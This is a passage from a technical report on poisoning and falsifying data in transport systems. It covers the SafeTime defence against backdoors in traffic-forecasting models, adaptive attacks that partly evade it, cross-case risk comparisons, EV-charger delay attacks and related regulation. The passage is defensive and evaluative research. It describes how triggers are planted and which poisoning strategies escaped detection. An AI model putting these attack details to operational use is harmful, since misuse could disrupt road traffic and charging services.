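A shared deviation is hard to recognise in traffic because genuine flow also rises at hundreds of detectors every weekday morning. SafeTime removes this repetition by comparing suspicious moments with the same time on other days.

It first finds changes that are unusual for their time of day, then calculates

excess recurrence = similarity at the suspicious moments − average similarity at the same times on other days.

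An ordinary morning rise in traffic appears in both terms and largely cancels out, while a rise that the attacker planted at 08:10 on certain days appears mainly in the first term. SafeTime looks for such planted patterns both within one detector's record and across several detectors. It tests each detector against a pattern calculated from the others, so that a detector is not flagged merely for matching its own data.

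The contrast was strong in the published attacks because they reuse the same shape. The planted continuations had a median correlation of 1.00 across detectors, compared with 0.05–0.16 for clean data from the same detectors at the same time on other days.

However, the comparison days come from the same untrusted record. There were so many poisoning events that 50–72% of the comparison periods overlapped another event on the same detector, which weakens the contrast. The method also does not separate weekdays from weekends, but this caused few false alarms on the clean traffic data, where SafeTime flagged only five of 835 detectors.

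After a further check for patterns that other detectors cannot explain, SafeTime replaces the training answers for every flagged detector c with an estimate from the unflagged ones:

estimated reading = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ.

Here xⱼ is the reading at unflagged detector j at the same moment, and the weights β come from regression. SafeTime may have missed some poisoned periods, so it replaces all of the flagged detector's answers but leaves the past readings unchanged. A history containing a trigger is now followed by an estimate of ordinary traffic, so SafeTime breaks the association without finding the trigger.

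### How much of the backdoor remains

The researchers count a triggered forecast as a success for the attacker if it lies closer to the attacker's pattern than to the traffic that really followed. This can also happen by chance, so they define

implanted effect = success rate with the trigger − success rate without it.

BackTime was tested on the three PeMS traffic datasets, a weather dataset and an electricity dataset, with six forecasting models. SafeTime reduced the mean implanted effect from 0.644 to 0.013. The table shows only the traffic results, averaged over the six models.

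| Dataset | No defence, no trigger | No defence, trigger | Implanted effect, no defence | SafeTime, trigger | TimeGuard, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 18.2% | 78.7% | 0.605 | 16.2% | 20.1% |
| PEMS04 | 20.6% | 70.7% | 0.501 | 19.8% | 24.0% |
| PEMS08 | 21.7% | 74.6% | 0.529 | 19.6% | 24.4% |

On traffic data, SafeTime and TimeGuard both removed most of BackTime's effect. SafeTime also slightly lowered the forecast error on ordinary traffic, while TimeGuard raised it by 2–5%. The two defences differed more against TDBA, where the attacker's success rate was 29–32% with SafeTime and 53–60% with TimeGuard.

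BackTime's triggers had an effect of 0.644 on poisoned models and 0.115 on control models trained on clean data, so poisoning accounts for roughly 0.53 of the effect. TDBA's triggers had a mean effect of 0.185 on poisoned models and 0.207 on clean ones. By this measure, TDBA worked no better with poisoning than without it, and its triggers acted mainly as decision-time falsification.

SafeTime's result of 0.013 is also lower than the 0.115 for clean models. This is probably because its training data still contain triggers, now followed by ordinary traffic, so the model learns to ignore them.

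The researchers mainly used the FEDformer model for DEBA-MTS and IFBA. On the traffic datasets, the implanted effects of the two attacks were 0.58–0.80 before the defence and at most 0.05 after it. On another model, iTransformer, IFBA's effect was still as high as 0.12 after the defence.

### An attacker who knows the defence

Obioma and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows SafeTime's algorithm, its settings and the exact data the defender will receive. This attacker starts from BackTime, varies the false continuations, runs SafeTime's detection stage, and changes the data again wherever SafeTime flags a detector. The search covered 70 candidate datasets.

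SafeTime still found 351 of the 352 attacked channels, including every attacked traffic detector. On the traffic datasets, the implanted effect of these attacks was 0.61–0.80 without a defence and at most 0.014 with SafeTime. Poisoning different detectors at different times made them harder to find (SafeTime found 51–88 of 107), but the backdoor also almost disappeared.

In another test, the false continuation rose if traffic had been rising and fell if it had been falling. These changes average about zero overall but not for a given history, so the proof does not rule out a backdoor. On PEMS03, SafeTime again found all 107 detectors and reduced the effect on iTransformer from about 0.55 to 0.05. The attack barely worked on FEDformer even without a defence.

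Smaller attacks had some success. One poisoned a single PEMS03 detector with few events and a weak trigger. It escaped detection, but its implanted effect was only 0.135. Another attacked a tenth of the PEMS04 detectors with a third of the usual number of events. SafeTime flagged only 11 of the 31 detectors, and the attacker's success rate fell only from 30% to 25%. In the electricity data, an attacker who gave up 95 of 96 channels kept a strong backdoor in the last one.

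The search was also fairly small, at 70 candidates. The attacker used the detection stage to screen them but did not optimise the poison against the whole defence, including relabelling and retraining. An attacker who searched more candidates or optimised against the whole defence might do better.

### Why most detectors must be clean and predictable

SafeTime needs enough clean detectors to reconstruct the attacked ones, and the researchers assume that the attacker controls a minority. When BackTime poisoned half of the detectors, SafeTime still worked on the traffic datasets, leaving an implanted effect of at most 0.093. But in one electricity test, it found only one of the 160 attacked channels, and the effect remained at 0.949. An operator whose whole archive had passed through one compromised server could not assume that most of it was clean.

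Readings from the clean detectors must also predict those from the attacked ones. This is easy in the PeMS data, where the other detectors explained 94–98% of the variation at the median detector. Time of day alone explained 76–80%. Neighbouring freeway detectors often count many of the same vehicles a few minutes apart. A lone detector on a rural road, or one on a city street with many side turnings, might have no such neighbours. In the weather data, the other channels explained less than half of the variation in four of the 21 channels.

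Relabelling could also remove genuine local events. If a crash affects only one flagged detector, an estimate from the others may show normal traffic, and the model will not learn from the crash. With five false alarms among 835 clean detectors, the mean forecast error after relabelling changed by only −0.5% to +0.2% on the three traffic datasets. Relabelling could do more harm where false alarms are more common or local disruption matters more.

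### Reaching the detectors

As with other backdoors, the attacker needs access twice, first to the stored readings and later to the live ones. To falsify a third of the record from the roadside, an attacker would have to interfere with each of 107 freeway detectors about nine times a day for nearly two months. Editing the archive, or a copy that a developer downloads, would be far easier.

The trigger is harder to deliver, because the attacker must change live readings at the right detectors for 20 minutes. An attacker who controlled the traffic centre's incoming data could do this for many detectors at once. Liu and colleagues suggest that a TDBA attacker could instead control the traffic at a junction, so that the detectors accurately record the trigger. This might be possible in a few places, but a trigger is only a fraction of a standard deviation, and ordinary variation in traffic could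 easily obscure it.

An attack through a single detector would be weaker. When Obioma and colleagues poisoned one detector at a time, the implanted effect was 0.24 on PEMS03, 0.13 on PEMS04 and 0.28 on PEMS08. SafeTime flagged the poisoned detector in all nine of these tests.

Detectors also differ in how hard they are to attack. Zhu and colleagues suggest that urban roads may have newer and more secure equipment, while rural roads are easier targets but carry less traffic. Their method therefore weighs each detector's influence against the difficulty of attacking it. In their experiments, they measured that difficulty by the detector's number of connections, not by an estimate of its physical security.

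An operator can make archive tampering easier to find by keeping an unalterable copy of the readings as they arrive and comparing it with the data used for training. This would not reveal readings that were false on arrival. The operator needs to check those against a separate source, such as camera counts or speeds from phones.

### From a wrong forecast to a traffic jam

The harm depends on what uses the forecast. Lin and colleagues cite Google's Project Green Light as an example of a system that uses traffic forecasts to time signals, and warn that false forecasts could cause widespread congestion. Zhu and colleagues name two other uses, route guidance and ride-hailing dispatch. In their survey, Wang and colleagues mention that poisoning a small set of sensors could reduce network efficiency.

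These experiments measure forecast errors, not delays to drivers, and a large statistical effect may have little practical effect. With SafeTime in place, triggered forecasts on PEMS03 differed from BackTime's pattern by about 39 vehicles per five minutes, or roughly 470 vehicles an hour. This difference is about twice the normal forecast error and gives a rough idea of how far the pattern lies from an ordinary forecast.

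Suppose a freeway takes 10 minutes to drive when empty, has a capacity of 6,000 vehicles an hour, and will carry 5,000. With the standard travel-time formula from the phone example, the correct forecast is 10.7 minutes. Adding 470 vehicles to the predicted flow raises the forecast to 11.0 minutes, and few drivers would change route to save 20 seconds. Flow is also an ambiguous sign of congestion, because fewer vehicles pass a detector in a jam. A false forecast of low speed, like those Zhu and colleagues created, would affect route guidance more directly.

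A control system that acts at a threshold could react more strongly. If it started restricting traffic at an on-ramp once the forecast reached 5,400 vehicles an hour, the false forecast of 5,470 would delay drivers for no reason. How long the restriction lasted would depend on how often the system updated its plan. BackTime's trigger remains complete in the model's one-hour history for only nine consecutive forecasts, or about 40 minutes, and new readings would show the true flow within five minutes. A system that checked those readings could correct itself quickly unless it had already fixed its plan for the next hour.

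Measuring the delay would require a simulation in which a signal controller or navigation service acts on the poisoned forecasts and the resulting traffic feeds back into the detectors. The I-SIG experiments used such a simulation for false vehicle messages, so their results are in terms of delay.

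## How the cases compare in access, reach and risk

The experiments on the eight cases measure harm in different units, such as forecast error, minutes of delay and metres of drift, so nobody can rank the attacks by the size of the harm alone. The table compares what each attacker needs, how far the harm spreads and how realistic the best test was. The last column gives the defence with the most experimental support, though that support is weak in several rows.

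| Data source | Function | Stage | Access needed | Knowledge assumed | Scale of harm | Strongest test | Best-supported defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded trajectories | Lane-change classification | Training | Editing the training records | Full | Depends on how an operator uses the classifier | Recorded data | Check against a second source (tested only on queue estimates) |
| Satellite and motion sensors | Localisation | Decision | Counterfeit satellite signals near a moving car | Little, though practice on the same model of car helps | One vehicle | Real vehicle at low speed, with false positions inserted in software | Camera check of the car's place in its lane |
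| Camera and LiDAR data | Perception | Training | Editing scans or labels, then placing a trigger on the road | Usually some training data but not the model | Any vehicle with the poisoned model that meets the trigger | Experimental vehicle | Further training on trusted clean data (partly effective) |
| Driving logs | Prediction and driving decisions | Training | Editing logs or supplying the model, then driving nearby | Much of the data, or the whole model | Vehicles near the trigger | Small robot cars | Tuning against worst-case data changes (one type of cruise control) |
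| Basic safety messages | Signal control | Decision | One certified car | From full to almost none | A junction and its approaches | Simulation of a real junction's traffic | Planning further ahead (only if every car is connected) |
| Model updates | Shared learning and message checking | Training | Several participating vehicles | The shared model, which every participant receives | Every vehicle that uses the shared model | Simulation with real images | Excluding vehicles that repeatedly send suspicious updates |
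| Phone locations | Traffic maps | Decision | Real or imitated phones | Almost none | One road, or part of a city in simulation | Live service | Proof that phones have met on the road |
| Detector readings | Forecasting | Both | Stored readings, live readings or both | Training data or a copy of the model | Forecasts for a corridor or network | Recorded data | Replacing suspect detectors' training answers |

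Attacks on signals and traffic maps need the least access because they use channels that operators have opened to the public. Their harm is mostly local and fades soon after the false data stop. A poisoned perception or driving model can spread to a whole fleet, but each activation requires a trigger at a particular place. The federated attack on road-surface models is more worrying because it needs no trigger, so every vehicle with the shared model may mistake standing water for dry road.

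The tests also provide different evidence. A test on recorded data can show that a model makes an error, and a simulation can estimate how the error affects traffic. A test on a vehicle shows whether the error reaches the steering, and only a test on a live service shows whether false data get past the operator's own filters. Researchers have tested live services only for traffic maps, and they did not poison the training data of a system in public use in any of the eight cases. Gupta and Passerone propose a common set of datasets, measures and test procedures for vehicle vision, which would at least make results within the perception row comparable.

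### Risk as impact times likelihood

Wang and colleagues also rate the risk of each group of attacks. They define risk as impact times likelihood and assign each factor one of three levels, using definitions that NIST published in 2002.

An attack has high impact if it may cause death or serious injury, a very costly loss of major assets, or significant harm to an organisation's mission, reputation or interests. Medium impact covers injury and costly losses. Likelihood is high if the attacker is highly motivated and capable and the existing controls are ineffective. It is low if the attacker lacks motivation or capability, or if the controls work. Because the ratings are categories rather than numbers, their product is a cell in a three-by-three grid. Attacks rated high on both scales get priority for defence.

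| Attack | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| GNSS spoofing | High | High |
| False messages to connected-vehicle signals | High | High |
| Attacks on traffic estimation and prediction | High | High |
| False data at collection or storage, including traffic maps | High | High |
| Camera attacks | High | Medium |
| Backdoors in vehicle control | High | Medium |
| Attacks on sensor-fusion localisation | High | Low |
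| LiDAR spoofing | Medium | Low |

The ratings are tentative and expected to change once real-world data exist. Attacks of this kind are mostly still in the research phase, so past incidents provide no base rate. One earlier attempt at numerical scores relied on a database of general software flaws that has little to do with transport data.

Even as rough judgements, the ratings separate the attacks poorly, since 15 of the 22 groups have high impact and six are high on both scales. Wang and colleagues also account for backup systems inconsistently. They lower the impact of LiDAR spoofing to medium because cameras can cross-check the LiDAR, and they lower the impact of attacks on platoons because each car has emergency braking. They make no such allowance for GNSS spoofing, although they note that modern vehicles mostly combine GNSS with other sensors. Random false positions almost never drove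 a car using Baidu's fusion software off the road. Rating GNSS spoofing high on both scales is therefore reasonable for a vehicle that relies on GNSS alone, but too pessimistic for simple spoofing of a car with good sensor fusion.

### Two probabilities in one rating

A larger problem lies in the likelihood scale, which combines how often somebody tries an attack with how often an attempt works:

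likelihood = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

Wang and colleagues argue that a white-box attacker is more likely to succeed, but that white-box attacks are less likely to happen because few people can get the necessary knowledge. Both points are sensible, but a single risk rating does not show which of them decided the result.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody tries attack A, which works 90% of the time, and a 30% chance that somebody tries attack B, which works 3% of the time. Each attack then has a 0.9% chance of being tried and succeeding in a given year. If someone published a tool that made A as likely to be tried as B, that chance would rise to 27% for A. An operator who knew only the 0.9% figure would have no warning of this increase.

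Sensor fusion is one such case. The attack is unlikely because it is hard to launch against a moving car. Once launched, FusionRipper usually pushed the car off the road, even when other researchers repeated the test under stricter conditions. The survey's table also lists the attack as white-box, but Shen and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not see inside the software. Better spoofing equipment could therefore make the attack much more likely without any leak of Baidu's code.

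Attacks on connected-vehicle signals deserve their high rating for chance of success, because one false message nearly always increased delay in the I-SIG simulations. The chance of an attempt is probably low for now. The attack needs a junction that times its lights using messages from vehicles, and the US government estimates that the necessary equipment is decades from widespread use. The impact rating is also doubtful. Wang and colleagues say that such attacks compromise safety as well as efficiency, but the I-SIG attacker could trigger only signal plans that the controller might have produced from genuine messages. Long delays at a junction fit the definition of medium impact better, unless they hold up an ambulance or spread across a city.

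The single entry for traffic prediction covers both falsified live readings and attacks on training. It is rated high impact on the argument that many travellers follow routes based on predicted travel times. That is plausible for a large navigation service, but the forecasting experiments did not measure delays to drivers. A backdoor also requires access twice, which makes an attempt less likely than the high rating implies.

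### The misfiled camera study

Placing an attack at the wrong stage can also distort its risk rating. The survey lists the study of light shone into a camera under label flipping during training, and rates that whole group as high impact and medium likelihood.

Wang and colleagues give two general reasons to expect such an attack to succeed less often. Flipped labels are easier to notice than small changes to features, and an attacker who can alter only training data cannot adjust to conditions on the road. Neither reason applies to someone aiming a light at a camera, who needs no dataset and can see whether the car reacts. But the car's software can easily detect a blinded camera because the image is plainly unusable, whereas a model trained on false labels shows no such sign.

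The scale of harm also differs, because a light affects one car for as long as it shines, while false labels could affect every car that receives the model. The table below splits the entries in this way. The new ratings are judgements based on the experiments and are no more precise than the originals.

| Attack | Original rating (impact, likelihood) | Harm from one success | Chance of an attempt today | Chance that an attempt works |
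|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor-fusion localisation | High, low | High, for one vehicle | Low | High |
| Connected-vehicle signals | High, high | Medium, around one junction | Low | High |
| Traffic prediction, live readings | High, high | Unmeasured | Low to medium | High |
| Traffic prediction, backdoor | High, high | Unmeasured | Low | High without a defence, low with a good one |
| Camera, blinding light | High, medium | High, for one vehicle | Medium | Uncertain, since the car can detect it |
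| Camera, false training labels | High, medium | High, for every vehicle with the model | Low | Depends on who reviews the labels |

The difference between blinding and false labels matters most when choosing a defence. A manufacturer would guard against blinding by fitting a second sensor and programming the car to slow down when an image becomes unusable. To catch false labels, it would check the training set against a model trained on separate data. The original entry points towards checking the training set even for the blinding study, where the sensor and slowdown measures are the appropriate defence.

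### Signal timing, ramp meters and message signs

The survey also rates attacks on infrastructure functions outside the eight cases. Many of these attacks take control of equipment directly and need no false data. For example, Wang and colleagues cite Ghena and others (2014), who examined how an intruder on the wireless network that links signal controllers could change their timing settings. In later simulations, altering the share of green time on a grid of Manhattan streets, or targeting several busy junctions at once, caused large losses of traffic flow or increases in delay.

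Wang and colleagues rate these attacks on fixed-time signals as medium for both impact and likelihood. They argue that the danger to road users is limited because a controller switches to flashing red if a malfunction creates conflicting movements, such as green lights for two streets at once. This safeguard does not prevent a signal plan that is safe but inefficient.

An attack by Ghafouri and others (2016) is closer to data poisoning. Even a fixed-time plan depends on measurements, because engineers calculate the green times from recorded traffic flows. The researchers treated the choice of false flow readings as a bi-level problem and found that a few compromised sensors could cause severe congestion. The bad plan would stay in use until engineers recalculated it, so the attack combines falsified measurements with the lasting effect of a training-time attack. (The survey's summary table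 files this work under ramp metering, although its text describes signals at junctions.)

Some road authorities detect travellers by the Bluetooth or Wi-Fi signals from their devices. Wang and colleagues consider these detectors more vulnerable than wired loops in the road. An attacker can imitate a wireless device from the kerb, but needs a vehicle or access to the wiring to deceive a loop.

Ramp meters are signals that control how many cars may join a freeway. Reilly and others (2016) studied an attacker who takes over the meters to create a chosen pattern of congestion, for example to jam a whole network or help someone escape a police pursuit. The survey rates this as high impact and medium likelihood. Escaping a pursuit is a clearer motive than most attacks in this field have, but the attacker must arrange control of the right meters in advance.

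Unlike in the eight cases, false information on a variable message sign goes straight to drivers without a model processing it. Wang and colleagues rate attacks on these signs as high impact and low likelihood. The rating must depend on what the sign does, since a false warning of delays may send some drivers on a detour, while a false lane direction could cause a head-on collision.

Georgia has equipment of the more dangerous kind. *Smart Highways Need Stronger Protection* (Hale, 2026) describes reversible lanes on Interstate 75, where remotely controlled gates change the direction of traffic at different times of day. Small industrial computers raise and lower such gates based on sensor data. In December 2025, Georgia Tech researchers began working with the state's transport department to secure this network. They have collected data from it to build a model that recognises irregularities,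 and they study the gate controllers in a simulation of the system. Like other learned detectors, such a model would need clean training data.

### Delayed charging in a taxi fleet

The most detailed economic estimate among these other functions is for electric-vehicle charging. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DCA*, simulated an attack that slows charging without stopping it. A compromised fast charger gives the car a false figure for how full its battery is, which is decision-time falsification. A nearly full battery takes less current, so the car accepts a slower charge that stays within its safety limits. The charger also sends its operator a log that looks normal, and a driver who waits a little longer than usual has no obvious reason to report a fault.

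The simulation covered 1,400 electric taxis and 215 fast-charging ports, which served a quarter of New York City's taxi trips from May 2016. After a normal first week, the attack ran for three weeks. An average delay of 10 minutes per charge had these effects:

- Taxis queued 12 minutes longer for a charger.
- The number of unfulfilled ride requests rose by 8%.
- Each driver lost $311.70 a week, or 10.7% of revenue.

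The extra queuing time exceeds the delay itself, presumably because a taxi can wait behind several others that are also charging slowly. The ten-minute delay would lengthen a charge from 20% to the usual target of 78% by more than half, since the simulated battery gains about 3.3 percentage points a minute and would otherwise need less than 18 minutes.

Guo and colleagues then tried five anomaly detectors, including an Isolation Forest. Each compared a charge's length, time of day and starting battery level with past records. The best result still left drivers with a weekly loss of 3.8%, and the detectors added $36,000 in repair costs.

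These results assume a very capable attacker. The simulation starts with every port compromised. After a repair, a port has a 10% chance of being compromised again in each half-hour, so it stays clean for about five hours on average. The researchers call this conservative because they assume infection requires physical access. But an attacker would then have to keep returning to repaired chargers all over the city, day and night, without getting caught. A more realistic attacker might reach a few chargers once, and the detectors would then have far more effect.

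The study's repair costs, however, are unrealistically low. It spreads an average repair bill of $214 over 120 three-hour visits, or $1.78 per visit, so $36,000 would pay for about 20,000 visits. Any realistic charge for a technician's time would make detection much more expensive than the study suggests, and false alarms would become a serious cost.

The experiment also adds delays to a simulated fleet and does not test the false battery reading on a car. A car's battery management system measures the battery's voltage and current itself, so the attack would work only if the system used the charger's figure instead. Even then, the car's record of the energy it received each minute could expose the attack if the fleet operator collected that record from the car rather than the charger.

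The survey rates charging attacks as high impact and medium likelihood. The taxi result is a loss of about 11% of revenue, with no injuries, which on its own supports a medium impact rating. Wang and colleagues also include in this group attacks that destabilise the power grid through chargers. These could do more harm and would deserve a separate rating.

### Security and safety standards for vehicles

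No general international rule requires transport operators to prove that their training data have not been poisoned. The closest binding rule for vehicles is UN Regulation No. 155, in force since 2021, which covers cybersecurity in general. It requires manufacturers to run a certified cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type, including those from suppliers, and monitor vehicles for attacks after sale. The EU has applied the regulation to all new cars since July 2024, but the United States does not apply it.

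The regulation's list of threats includes spoofed GNSS and V2X messages and Sybil attacks, all decision-time attacks. The regulation has no separate requirement for training datasets, so it covers poisoning only through the general duty to assess risks. A manufacturer that buys labelled images could reasonably treat the labelling company as a supplier risk. The duty does not apply to road authorities or navigation services.

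ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard from 2021, sets out how manufacturers can do this work. Its risk method avoids part of the problem with the survey's ratings. It scores safety, financial, operational and privacy impacts separately, and it uses an attack's feasibility instead of its likelihood. One common way to score feasibility considers the time, expertise, product knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker needs. Requiring inside knowledge therefore always lowers the feasibility score, and the attacker's motives do not affect it.

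ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with the safety of AI in road vehicles and covers data in much more detail. It treats a dataset as something that engineers specify, build, verify and maintain, much like a component. It is also voluntary, and it mainly addresses unsafe behaviour caused by errors and shortcomings rather than by an attacker. Some of the same work would still help against poisoning. For example, a team that has specified how many images of red lights it needs, and from where, is better placed to notice images it didn't request.

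The distinction between poisoning and evasion comes from NIST's attack taxonomy, which imposes no duties. People writing contracts or risk assessments can use its terms to state which stage of an attack a test covered, and the camera entry shows why this is useful.

### The EU AI Act: indirect for vehicles, delayed for traffic control

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the most explicit rules on poisoned data. For systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, Article 10 requires training data to be managed suitably, with attention to their origin, and to be as free of errors as possible. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data or pretrained components. It also covers inputs designed to make a model err, so it applies to attacks both during training and when the model is in use.

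The European Union's requirements for high-risk AI do not bind transport operators yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, which include road traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

For products such as cars, which have their own approval laws, the amended Act applies only its classification rule and a few other provisions, which do not include Articles 10 and 15. Instead, according to the European Commission's *Article 109*, the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" in the technical rules for automated vehicles under the EU's vehicle-safety regulation. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 27 July 2026 as the date from which this provision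 applies. The duty falls on the Commission, so a carmaker will have a specific obligation to guard its training data against poisoning only if the Commission includes one in those rules.

For traffic management, the Act covers AI that serves as a safety component. The 2026 amendment defines a safety component as a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Systems meant solely for efficiency, convenience or user assistance do not have a safety purpose under this definition.

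The European Commission's draft guidelines, *Critical Infrastructure*, list AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as an example of a high-risk system, but exclude a platform that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a commentary on the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the category a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once.

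On this reading, a controller like I-SIG would be high-risk. A supplier might object that its purpose is to reduce delay and that separate hardware enforces safe green times, but the Commission's examples of the dangers of a faulty controller include gridlock and blocked ambulances, which weakens that objection. A navigation app that only advises drivers would probably fall outside the category, as would a forecasting model whose output a traffic engineer reads before deciding what to do. If the same forecasts set the signals automatically, the combined system would probably be high-risk, and its supplier would have to consider the archive of detector readings as well as the controller.

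Older systems may be exempt from these duties for some time. If a supplier has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the requirements apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, which would include most signal controllers, the Act as adopted in 2024 sets a final deadline of 2 August 2030. Whether retraining counts as a significant design change matters for poisoning, because a controller that learns from new traffic data can change its behaviour while its documented design stays the same.
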